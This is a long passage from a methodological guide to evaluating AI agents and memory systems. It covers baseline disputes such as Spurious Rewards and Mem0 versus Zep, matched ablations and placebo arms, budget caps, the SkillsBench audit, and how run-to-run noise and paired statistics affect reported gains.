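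Adding the gains to 49.4 gives 70.8% after training on random rewards and 78.5% after training on correct ones. If the model really started at 64.3%, the gains shrink to 6.5 and 14.2 points. Graphcore Research rightly notes that some of the gain survives. But this correction also compares scores across stacks, because the 64.3% comes from one setup and the 70.8% from another. A better setup might also have raised the trained model's score, and then the original gain could be nearly right. Or it might have helped only the untrained model, if the trained model had learned to cope with a poor prompt or answer format. Chandak and colleagues compared reported numbers and did not rerun the trained models, so they could not tell which of these was true. Their evidence undermines the claimed size of the gains but does not establish the true size.

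Chandak and colleagues also acknowledged that the Qwen developers' scores came from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models answered without any. They conceded that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argued that training that improves reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the criticised Spurious Rewards team, gives some support for this view. It describes a "spurious prompt" that improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, with no training.

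The 64.3% came from a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which shares an author, Ameya Prabhu, with the blog post. The papers on two other training methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, also report about 64% for the untrained model, so the figure doesn't depend on one group. More importantly, Hochlehnert and colleagues reran many trained models alongside their starting models in one setup, with ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later reran some of the same models in their own setup, averaging 32 attempts per problem. Three models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B appear in both studies. The last two columns use the starting model's AIME'24 score from the first study, 28.7%.

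| Model | Published | Rerun, Hochlehnert and colleagues | Rerun, Tu and colleagues | Gain, published score | Gain, first rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 14.4 | 8.3 |

The scores from the two reruns are much closer to each other than either is to Open-RS3's published score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement from Open-RS3 or STILL-3, while DeepScaleR's gains persisted across benchmarks.

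The training did produce substantial gains when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested methods that start from a base model, one without such earlier training in reasoning. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, a gain of 12 to 15 points on one stack. That is about half the gain Shao and colleagues reported for correct rewards. The developer's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%.

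Published scores can be lower than a rerun as well as higher. Of the 14 that Tu and colleagues checked, 8 were higher than their rerun and 6 were lower. Some of the differences come from averaging attempts differently, and Tu and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that scores are sensitive to evaluation choices. They conclude that reinforcement learning is still effective, but that claims about reasoning should stay provisional until both models have had the same budget.

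*Spurious Rewards* has since passed peer review and appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026 with the same two gains. It now attributes the effect of random rewards to a quirk of the training algorithm, which can amplify habits the model already had. Tu and colleagues tested for memorisation by showing Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, and it still answered 58% of them correctly. On AIME problems from 2025, which it is less likely to have seen in training, it got none right. The AIME problems are also harder, so the contrast overstates the memorisation, but it's hard to explain the 58% without some memorisation.

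In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues built test sets free of leaked problems and found that only accurate rewards reliably helped. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the conflicting conclusions in this literature to differences in how well models already fit the task. Others can resolve the baseline dispute by scoring the model before and after training on a single setup, since the Spurious Rewards team links to its code and models.

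### Mem0 and Zep

Companies that sell competing products may still dispute a comparison when one of them runs both systems itself. Mem0 and Zep both sell memory for agents. In April 2025, the Mem0 team published a paper with results on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations between two people. A language model graded the answers. Mem0 scored 66.9%, a version that stores facts as a graph scored 68.4%, and Zep, which the Mem0 team ran itself, scored 66.0%.

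Zep replied in a blog post in May that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly. The test had assigned the user role to both speakers in each conversation, although Zep is designed for one user and one assistant. It had also added each message's timestamp to the text instead of using Zep's timestamp field, a serious problem because many of the benchmark's questions are about dates. Zep reported a score of 84% with what it considered a correct setup.

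This number was also wrong. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, of which 446 are adversarial, meaning the conversation does not contain the answer. Both companies meant to leave these out. Mem0's co-founder Deshraj Yadav pointed out that Zep had counted its correct answers to the adversarial questions but divided by only the other 1,540 questions. A perfect system would score 129% by that method. Yadav's recalculation and rerun gave Zep 58.4%. Zep acknowledged the error and revised its score to 75.1%, but stood by its complaints about the setup.

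Zep has scored 58.4%, 66.0% and 75.1% on the same questions, leaving aside the miscalculated 84%. This spread of 16.7 points is many times the difference between the products in Mem0's paper. Each company got the better result for the product it sells. That could happen without bad faith, since each knew how to configure its own product. A recovery check could have caught some of the discrepancy early. Zep had already published scores on two other memory benchmarks, and Mem0 could have tested its installation of Zep against those before running LoCoMo.

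Mem0's paper also included a baseline with no memory product, in which the model received the entire conversation. This baseline scored 72.9%, higher than either product in that paper. The conversations averaged about 26,000 tokens, which fit comfortably into the model's input. Only Zep's revised figure for itself is higher, but it comes from a different setup, so it can't show that Zep beats the full-context baseline. Mem0's paper reported that its product saved more than 90% of the tokens used by the full-context method. That cost saving is a good reason to buy a memory product, but the argument over which company led on accuracy drew attention away from it.

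### When nobody can rerun the rival

Sometimes the rival system is closed, or its developer has withdrawn the model it used. If the rival is still on sale, the team can test it as a customer would, on the same tasks and with the same grader. The team should report the test dates, because the vendor may change the product at any time, and state that it could not control the model or the budget. The result compares two products and provides little evidence about the methods inside them.

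If the earlier agent's code is public but its model is no longer available, the team can run the code with a current model. It should say that it could not check whether the code reproduces the published score. The result can be labelled "the earlier agent's code with our model", since the agent's name alone would suggest the published configuration. A reimplementation from the paper's description needs a more explicit warning, because a poor result may be due to errors in the reimplementation.

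If the team can't run anything, it may be able to compare the two agents through a third system that has scores on both stacks. Suppose the earlier paper also reported 52% for a small open-source agent, and this agent scores 57% on the team's stack. The earlier agent beat it by 9 points and the new agent beats it by 11, which suggests a 2-point advantage for the new agent. This calculation assumes that the change of stack would have helped the earlier agent exactly as much as it helped the open-source one. The interactions in MedicalHarness are a reason to doubt this. The estimate is also more uncertain than a direct comparison because it uses four scores instead of two. With 500 tasks each, and treating the scores as independent, the 95% interval is 2 points plus or minus about 8.5. This method can show that most of a 7-point gap may come from the stack, but it can rarely show which agent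 is better.

If the team has no run that connects the two stacks, it can still include the published score as context, in its own row, with whatever is known about its conditions and without calculating a difference. The team could write: "The earlier agent's published score is 61%, obtained with an older model, a different harness and a limit of 50 steps. We could not rerun the agent, and we do not know how much of the gap between its score and ours comes from these differences."

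## Building a matched baseline without the component

On the team's stack, the new agent leads the earlier one by 1.6 points. To find out how much of that lead comes from the memory, the team needs one more arm: its own agent on the same 500 tasks with the memory switched off. Suppose this arm passes 335 tasks, or 67.0%. Then

68.0 − 66.4 = (68.0 − 67.0) + (67.0 − 66.4) = 1.0 + 0.6

The memory accounts for 1.0 point and the other differences between the agents for 0.6. A net gain of 5 tasks may well be luck. More runs would help to settle that, but they can't correct the error from a badly built no-memory arm.

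### What "off" means

The team's memory module writes notes, stores them, searches them, and adds instructions to the prompt about how to use them. If the team only empties the store, the instructions remain and the agent still uses steps on searches that return nothing. This baseline shows what the notes contribute. To claim that "the memory module improved the agent," the team needs a baseline without the whole module, including its instructions, which shows what the module contributes after its overhead. Jarmak points out that removing a skill can also shorten the prompt, which may itself affect the result, and suggests an intermediate arm when a control can't keep everything else the same.

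Some components can't be removed without a replacement. An agent can work without a memory, but it needs something to decide what to do next. To remove a planner, the team has to replace it with a simpler one, and the measured effect is relative to that substitute. The team could also add an arm that replaces the memory with a simpler method, such as plain retrieval from old transcripts, to see whether the memory performs better.

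The control agent must not get the same help by another route. If it can leave files behind for the next task, it has a kind of memory even with its memory module off. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether records of earlier work on a codebase help a coding agent with later tasks. With free web access and no memory, the agent passed 93.3% of 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, often by finding the published fixes. With search engines and code-hosting sites blocked, it passed 73.2%. In the first setup, no memory system could have added more than 6.7 percentage points.

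### What stays the same

The model version, harness revision, prompts, tools, limits, tasks and grader should be identical in both arms. Otherwise the subtraction measures everything that changed.

Prompts are easy to overlook because a component often comes with its own instructions. *NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises engineers on running language models efficiently. It combines a knowledge base built from 2,627 source files, an orchestration layer with several agent roles, and a simulator. In 14 of the test tasks, new evidence arrives after the first answer, and the system has to revise its advice or keep it. On these tasks, NoeVera without its simulator scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a generic tool-using agent scored 0.46. The generic agent scored 0.63 when it was given NoeVera's instructions for writing the final answer. About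 two thirds of the gap therefore came from instructions that any agent could have used. The remaining 0.08 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.13) is a much better estimate of what the knowledge base and orchestration added.

The team also tuned its prompts with the memory on, so they may work less well without it. Keeping the same prompts shows how much the current agent would lose if its memory were removed, while retuning them for the no-memory arm shows whether someone building a new agent should include a memory. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the report has to state which one the team ran.

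A memory also needs contents that don't include the answers. Jarmak warns that a memory writer with access to the correct answers can store them, and that freezing the memory afterwards doesn't help. Chen and colleagues built each memory only from work that came before the test task, screened out earlier changes that revealed the solution, and froze the memory. They then ran each test task three times from the same frozen memory, so no attempt could help another.

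Selecting tasks based on the control's results can also bias the comparison. Chen and colleagues first ran the agent without memory three times on all 344 tasks. They kept the 133 tasks it failed at least twice, to test whether memory helped, and 50 of the 211 it passed at least twice, to test whether memory did harm. The overall pass rate implies that the agent had passed at least 98% of its attempts on those 211 tasks. In fresh runs on the 50, still without memory, it passed 94.0%. The draw of 50 tasks may explain part of the drop, but some of the original passes were lucky.

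The evaluation used the fresh runs as the baseline. Five memory systems, given a mixture of related and unrelated history, averaged 93.5% on these tasks, half a point below that baseline. Compared with the runs used to select the tasks, the same average would have looked like a loss of almost 5 points.

### Placebo arms

In a drug trial, the placebo looks like the treatment but lacks the active ingredient. A placebo for the team's memory would put the same number of notes, at the same length, in the same place in the prompt, but choose them at random. The total effect then splits in two:

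memory − nothing = (memory − placebo) + (placebo − nothing)

The first bracket is the value of getting relevant notes, and the second is the effect of getting notes at all, including any distraction caused by a longer prompt.

To show that its search works, a team should compare the retrieved notes with random notes from its own store. Random notes are still about similar software and may contain generally useful advice, so if they help as much as the retrieved notes, the search adds nothing, though the notes themselves might. To show that its notes contain useful knowledge, the team should compare them with meaningless filler of the same length, which controls only for length and position.

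A placebo of this kind may itself hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues added unrelated tasks to the history, the average rate at which memory turned a success into a failure rose from 2.5% to 3.7% on the mostly solvable tasks, and from 7.1% to 8.0% on the hard ones. The increases are small, but they suggest that a random-notes arm could score below the no-memory arm. Comparing memory only with the placebo would then overstate its benefit over no memory, so the placebo should be added to the no-memory arm rather than replace it.

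Jarmak recommends another arm when testing memory systems, in which the agent gets the raw record of its earlier work. If the raw record helps as much as the notes the memory system distills from it, past experience is useful but the distillation adds nothing. In Chen and colleagues' test on the 133 hard tasks, the agent passed 35.3% with no memory, up to 39.6% with raw records, and between 35.3% and 42.6% with the five memory systems. The best systems did slightly better than the raw records. However, the raw records cut the number of steps by about 34% across both groups of tasks, while the memory systems left it almost unchanged. The agent took fewer steps with raw records, but on the hard tasks it used 2.5 to 5 times as many input tokens as it did with no memory.

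### Whether the control may spend the saved budget

The agent with memory cost $410 to run. Suppose the agent without it costs $350, or $0.70 per task. Under free spending, each agent runs until it finishes or reaches the usual limits, and the $60 saved by removing memory goes unspent. Measured this way, memory adds 1.0 point and costs an extra $60.

Under a common cap of $410, the no-memory agent can use its spare $60 for about 85 second attempts at tasks that failed its own checks. If 10 of these succeeded, it would finish with 345 passes and beat the agent with memory. Adding memory would still raise this agent's score, but spending the same $60 on retries would raise it more.

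The signal that triggers a retry has to be available in real use. As Jarmak notes, a failed unit test or a compiler error qualifies, but the benchmark's hidden answer does not. Retries also help less than they would if attempts were independent, because agents tend to fail the same tasks again. With two independent attempts that each pass with probability p, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)². In the fresh no-memory runs by Chen and colleagues, 68 of the 133 hard tasks failed all three times. If attempts had been independent, with a 35.3% chance of passing on every task, about 36 would have done so.

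Guha Neogi and colleagues compared the full NoeVera system with a single-call baseline that uses its search methods but not its synthesised knowledge or orchestration. The baseline scored 0.60 with 28,000 tokens per question. They then raised its token use to 78,000, the same as NoeVera's, by letting it retrieve more and combine three answers. It scored only 0.63, against NoeVera's 0.80, so extra tokens, at least when used this way, explain little of the gap. The comparison did not match the simulator's running time or account for the $294 and 23 hours it took to build the knowledge base.

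A cost cap therefore has to specify how to count preparation costs. NoeVera costs $0.35 per question to run. Including the cost of building it raises this to $0.64 if spread over 1,000 questions, or $0.38 if spread over 10,000. How fair a cap is could therefore depend heavily on how many questions the system will answer.

### MemDelta

*MemDelta* (Wang, June 2026), a study of memory systems, changed one thing at a time and found that a single setting in the baseline reversed its main comparison. It used LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions, each with a history of about 50 chat sessions, or 115,000 tokens. Most of the arms used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. He et al. report 90.0% on the same benchmark for GPT-5.6 Luna with plain retrieval. The flaw in the comparison is unrelated to the model's age.

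Plain retrieval depends on an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so a program can find passages close in meaning to the question. Wang ran plain retrieval with two embedding models, the small, free MiniLM and a commercial one from OpenAI, and kept the code, passages, prompt and answering model the same. Mem0, the commercial memory product, needed about two hours and more than 1,000 model calls to process each history, so it ran on only 100 questions. Twelve of these runs crashed, leaving 88.

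| Arm | All 500 questions | The 88 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.2% | not stated |
| Random passages from the history | 3.2% | not stated |
| Plain retrieval, MiniLM | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| Plain retrieval, OpenAI embeddings | 53.4% | 73.9% |
| Mem0 | not run | 72.7% |

The placebo result is unusually clear. Random passages raised the no-memory score by 1 point, and relevant passages raised it by at least 45. The questions ask for personal facts, such as the name of a playlist, that no model could guess. The team's agent already passes 67% of its tasks without a memory, so a placebo could raise or lower its score by more than 1 point.

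Mem0 answered 64 of the 88 questions correctly and MiniLM retrieval answered 54, a difference of 11 percentage points. However, Mem0 uses OpenAI embeddings, and retrieval with OpenAI embeddings answered 65 correctly. The comparison with MiniLM therefore credited Mem0 with an advantage that the baseline could also have had. Using OpenAI embeddings for retrieval would have cost about one cent per history, while Mem0's processing cost at least 50 cents.

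This result does not show that Mem0's processing is useless, because the 90% interval for its difference from the stronger baseline runs from −10.8 to +8.4 points. The match is also approximate, because Mem0 used an older OpenAI embedding model than the baseline. However, dropping the crashed runs may have favoured Mem0.

The 88 questions also cover only two of the benchmark's six types. In the full benchmark, the better embeddings added about 11 points on those two types and 6.2 points over all six, but they lowered the score on questions about the user's preferences by 10 points. The reversal might not hold for the other four types, and Wang makes no claim about them.

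Even this careful study has one poorly matched comparison. Wang reports that an agent keeping its own notes scored 42%, below plain retrieval at 47%, but the agent's score covers the first 100 questions and the retrieval score covers all 500. On the 70 questions that both arms answered about facts the user had mentioned in a single session, the agent's notes scored 58.6% and MiniLM retrieval scored 75.7%. Retrieval still scores higher when the questions are matched, but the gap is 17 points instead of 5.

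The result of a matched comparison also depends on the answering model. Giving GPT-4o-mini the whole history instead of retrieved passages made little difference to its score. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 56% to 70% and lowered Claude Sonnet's from 44.7% to 14.0%, mostly because Sonnet replied that it could not find the information. A matched comparison on one model therefore supports a claim only about that model. Wang sensibly recommends testing at least two model families.

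### The SkillsBench audit

SkillsBench tests coding agents on 87 tasks with and without skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Its developers reported that human-written skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 points on average. In the November preprint *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) read the tasks' source code and reanalysed 8,769 runs. These runs form 1,531 pairs, each covering one agent configuration on one task, with up to three runs per condition. The average score was 26.5% without skills and 44.1% with them, a gain of 17.6 points.

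In three tasks, the grader applies a rule that appears in the skill but not in the task prompt. One task requires a distance calculated with a map projection that the prompt does not name. The grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. Three methods identify the same earthquake but give distances of 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km, and only the distance from the projection named in the skill passes.

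Another task asks for a spreadsheet with formulas. The grader reads the stored results and ignores the formulas, so a correct workbook fails if no program has calculated it. Zhang and Long graded two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without them passed three. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate before saving. The third task leaves out the definition of a flood, though the evidence here comes only from reading the code.

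On these three tasks, skills raised the average score from 4.5% to 73.0%. The tasks make up 4% of the pairs but account for 17% of the total gain, and without them the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Some of the gain on the three tasks may still come from useful guidance, because the skills contain more than the missing rules. Testing both arms with the rules stated in the prompt would settle this. Zhang and Long released corrected prompts but have not yet run agents on them. They also did not fully audit the two tasks with the next largest gains, so 17% may be an underestimate.

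Some runs in the "no-skill" arm had built-in skills and lacked only task-specific ones. Most of the configurations used the OpenHands harness, which can list 48 built-in skills in the agent's prompt. These appeared in 4 of the 6 no-skill runs whose prompts the project's maintainers had extracted, though six runs are too few to estimate how common this was. For three models tested in both OpenHands and their developers' own harnesses, the average gain was 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 in the developers' harnesses. The built-in skills might explain part of that difference, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

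The audit also found that skills lowered the score in 206 of the 1,531 pairs, and that 13 tasks had a net loss. Most of this apparent harm looks like noise. In statistical tests, 30 tasks showed a reliable gain and none showed a reliable loss. When Zhang and Long selected pairs with a loss and checked them on runs they had set aside, the average loss shrank from 55.6 points to 6.9. That is still distinguishable from zero, so some skills probably do harm some agents. Three runs per condition are too few to identify which, unless the harm exceeds roughly 24 to 30 points.

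One rule meant to avoid these losses loads a skill only when the agent scores below 80% without it. On the recorded runs, the rule appeared to gain 2.65 points over always loading the skill. It also appeared to gain 3.5 points after the researchers shuffled the "skill" and "no skill" labels, which removes any real effect. On runs set aside for checking, the gain was 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.90.

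The false gain arises because the same runs are used to decide whether to skip the skill and to score that decision. An agent that passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill has a 34% chance (0.7³) of passing all three no-skill runs. When that happens, the rule skips the skill and records a score of 100%, which is 30 points above the true rate. This luck adds about 10 points (0.34 × 30) to the expected score on that task. Anyone who uses the control arm to decide when a component should run needs fresh runs to test the decision.

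### Why single removals need not add up

The team has one component to test. Developers of larger systems often remove each part in turn and list the drops in performance, and readers may take each drop as that part's share of the improvement. Guha Neogi and colleagues tested all four combinations of two parts of NoeVera. Authority ranking favours more reliable sources, and synthesis adds pages that connect findings from different sources.

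| | Without authority ranking | With authority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Without synthesis | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| With synthesis | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Adding authority ranking alone gains 0.02, and adding synthesis alone gains 0.05. Adding both gains 0.09. Call the two separate gains a and b, and the remainder I, for interaction:

joint gain = a + b + I = 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.02

Removing authority ranking from the full system lowers the score by a + I, or 0.04, where a is the gain from adding authority ranking alone and I is the interaction between the two parts. Removing synthesis, whose separate gain is b, lowers it by b + I, or 0.07. The two losses sum to 0.11, more than the 0.09 the parts contribute together, because each loss includes the interaction. The separate gains sum to 0.07 because neither includes it. The same arithmetic applies to any two parts. Each score has an interval of 0.02 to 0.03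 on either side, so the interaction here could be zero, and the researchers call these differences descriptive.

The interaction can also be negative, when two parts do the same job. If two search methods find the same documents, removing either one does no harm, but removing both ruins the answers. A list of single removals would make both look useless. Guha Neogi and colleagues removed ten parts of NoeVera one at a time, and no removal lowered the score by more than 0.03. Replacing the whole orchestration with a generic agent lowered the score by 0.10, and replacing it with a single model call lowered it by 0.12, although the knowledge base stayed the same. Someone who read only the results of the single removals might conclude that every part could be removed with little loss, and end up with a much worse system after removing many of them.

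Developers can also start from a simple system and add parts in sequence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Better Activation Oracles* with language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Four changes to the recipe raised the score in steps from 0.244 to 0.435. The first, a new set of training questions, gave the largest gain, from 0.244 to 0.310.

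The size of each step in such a ladder depends on the order, so the steps don't divide credit cleanly even though they always sum to the total. In NoeVera's table, authority ranking adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with one of their later steps, which added text written by the model under study. The new training questions already drew on such text. Adding this text alone to the original recipe raised the score by 0.03, but its step in the ladder may be smaller or larger.

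Removing a part from the full system is the right test for a team deciding whether to keep it, while adding it to a plain agent is better for someone who wants to reuse it elsewhere. Testing every combination of ten parts would take 1,024 configurations, but testing the full system, a version without any of the ten, and ten single removals takes 12. If removing all ten lowers the score by far more than the single removals combined, some parts compensate for the loss of others, and developers can test those in groups.

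### Both scores beside the gain

The size of a gain doesn't show how much room there was for improvement. A 5-point gain removes one in eight failures if the baseline scored 60%, but all of them if it scored 95%.

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) presents SkillAudit, a tool that generates three tasks for any skill and runs each task with and without the skill. A language model marks the results against a checklist. The study covers 226 skills and six combinations of harness and model, with one run per condition. The last column below shows the gain divided by the share of items that the agent failed without the skill.

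| Harness and model | Without skill | With skill | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 87.8% | 24.8 | 67% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 85.4% | 20.7 | 59% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 90.3% | 18.5 | 66% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 94.6% | 18.3 | 77% |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.4% | 92.4% | 13.0 | 63% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 96.3% | 16.4 | 82% |

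Gains shrink as the baseline rises, with a correlation of −0.90, because stronger agents have fewer failures left to remove. The share of failures removed does not fall, and it is highest for the strongest baseline, so the smaller gains do not show that skills help strong agents less. Part of the correlation also comes from how the gain is calculated, as the score with skills minus the baseline score. If every agent scored the same with skills, the correlation would be exactly −1.

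A component cannot lower a baseline score that is already at the minimum or raise one that is already at the maximum. Without the skill, the agent failed every run in 921 of the 1,531 pairs that Zhang and Long analysed and passed every run in another 210. A benchmark full of impossible tasks will therefore hide any harm a component does, and one full of easy tasks will hide any benefit.

He and colleagues estimated the room for improvement by giving the model only the passages that contain the evidence. On LongMemEval-S, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.8% this way and 90.0% with plain retrieval, so a memory system could gain only about 3 points by finding better evidence. On PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark about users' preferences, it scored 69.7% with only the evidence and 48.4% with plain retrieval, a gap of 21 points, yet all 11 memory systems scored below plain retrieval with that model. Limited room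 for improvement may therefore explain the memory systems' poor results on LongMemEval-S, but not on PersonaMem-v2.

Selecting tasks by difficulty also changes the gain. On their 133 hard tasks, Chen and colleagues found that five memory systems raised the pass rate by an average of 4.6 points with relevant history and 3.5 with mixed history. If the 50 easier tasks represent the group of 211 they came from, weighting both groups by size gives average gains over the whole benchmark of about 2.3 and 1.0 points, respectively. A developer should expect these smaller gains on similar work.

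The report should also count rescues and losses, since the team's net gain of 5 tasks could come from 5 rescues and no losses, or from 40 rescues and 35 losses. Some of these changes will be due to chance, but many losses may point to a problem the team can fix. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts of failures on tasks that the agent reliably solved without memory, and found 115 in which a remembered solution had visibly misled the agent. Most often, the agent had applied an old fix to the wrong part of the code. Jarmak cites a study by Tank and Nama of nearly 6,000 runs in which the best skills did better mainly because they caused fewer losses.

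The team could therefore report: "On the same 500 tasks, the agent passed 340 (68.0%) with memory and 335 (67.0%) without it, a difference of 1.0 percentage point. The runs cost $410 with memory and $350 without it."

### The cost of a second arm

Cost is a common but usually weak objection to ablating a single component, because the control tends to be the cheaper arm. The team has already paid $410 for its headline result and needs another $350 for the control. In Wang's study, Mem0 was the more expensive arm.

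When the component is expensive, the evaluator can run both arms on a sample of the tasks. The sample should be random or balanced by type. Wang ran Mem0 on the first 100 questions in the benchmark's order, so the results cover only two of the six question types. A random 100 would have cost about the same and covered all six. He and colleagues took balanced samples of 20% and 10% from their two larger benchmarks. A smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of the component's effect, but that is still more useful than a precise score with no comparison.

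Programming a baseline is also becoming less work. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers that had introduced new deep-learning models, and asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable baseline for each. Each baseline had to be a single script that ran within 30 minutes without a graphics processor. The typical baseline closed 95.5% of the performance gap between a trivial predictor and the published model. On 12 of the tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published model.

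These baselines are simple alternatives, not ablations, so they can show that a complicated method is unnecessary but not which part of it works. The comparison also relies on published scores, and in most cases the task documentation given to Claude included the score to beat. None of the tasks involved an agent's memory or skills. But adding a switch that turns off a memory module is easier than building a competitive model from scratch, and SkillAudit already automatically creates arms with and without any skill it receives. A person still has to check that the switch removes everything it should. In the SkillsBench runs, reading a few of the no-skill prompts would have revealed the 48 skills listed there.

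## Telling a difference from run-to-run variation

The team's agent passed 340 tasks with its memory on and 335 with it off. The team needs to know how much the score varies across runs of an unchanged agent before it can attribute the 5-task difference to memory.

Rerunning a system can change its score in a way that looks like the effect of a component. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of LLM agents that identifies a patient's rare disease. One agent ranks the candidate diseases, and later agents check the result, propose follow-up questions or write it up. The researchers removed these later agents one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. None of the removals could affect the ranking, but the share of patients whose true disease was ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 points, because each rerun called the ranking agent again and its answers varied. In an ordinary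 ablation table, the largest change would have looked like evidence that the agent writing up the results made the diagnoses worse.

### Why the same system scores differently

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random. An agent reads its own earlier output, so one different word can lead to a different search, result and solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same software bug. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

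Both runs used a temperature of 0, at which the model should always choose the most probable token. But servers process requests in batches, and the batch can affect how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in rounding can change which one the model chooses.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation, and in one harness it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the system under test.

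When the grader is a language model, its grades also vary from run to run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with tools and images, reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 over three complete reruns. Grading the same recorded attempts three times, in a somewhat different setup, gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79.

An agent's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent, all scoring between 17.3% and 18.7%. The agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so it solved at least 15% of all tasks in some runs but not in others.

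Some evaluations are much more repeatable. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that reruns of three models on function-calling tasks differed with standard deviations of only 0.28 to 1.1 points. Changing the prompts moved the scores far more, about 58 times as much as rerunning did for a small Llama model. Rerun variation is therefore only a lower bound on the uncertainty in a score, and a gain that exceeds it may still depend on the wording of the prompt.

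### Measuring the noise

If a system's score has a standard deviation of σ from run to run, about 95% of the differences between two identical runs lie within this distance of zero:

1.96 × √2 × σ

The median σ in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment was 1.5 points, which gives a distance of 4.2 points. Two runs of the same agent could easily differ by 2 or 3 points, and someone could report that difference as an improvement.

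*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in images, applies this threshold to every comparison. Its σ is 0.70 points, which gives a threshold of 1.93, and the paper describes smaller differences as flat. The estimate pools 18 combinations of model and condition because three repeats of one combination are too few to estimate its variability well. The noisiest combination varied thirteen times as much as the quietest, so using a threshold estimated on a different model is risky.

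Repeating every configuration is expensive. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times and fifteen modified configurations only once, assuming that the modifications didn't change the run-to-run variation. It repeated nine other modified configurations, which made it possible to check that assumption. This is a sensible compromise when there are many variants to test.

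The timing of the runs also matters. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) points out that a bad period at the model provider during one of two runs looks like ordinary noise. If the team ran one arm on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a bad period could also look like an effect of the component being tested. Alternating between the arms task by task avoids this.

### The paired comparison

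The team knows which tasks each arm passed, which tells it more than the two totals. Suppose the results are:

| | Passed without memory | Failed without memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed with memory** | 305 | 35 |
| **Failed with memory** | 30 | 130 |

Write G for the 35 tasks gained, L for the 30 lost and n for all 500. Then

difference = (G − L)/n = 5/500 = 1.0 point

standard error = √(G + L − (G − L)²/n)/n = √64.95/500 ≈ 1.6 points

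This is Miller's paired standard error for pass/fail results. The 95% interval is −2.2 to +4.2 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would give −4.8 to +6.8. Pairing narrows the interval because most tasks are easy for both agents or hard for both, and those tasks cancel out.

McNemar's test uses only the 65 tasks whose outcome changed. If the memory made no difference overall, each would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Sixty-five tosses split 35 to 30, or more unevenly, about 62% of the time, so p = 0.62. The team would have needed a split of 41 to 24, a gain of 3.4 points, for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

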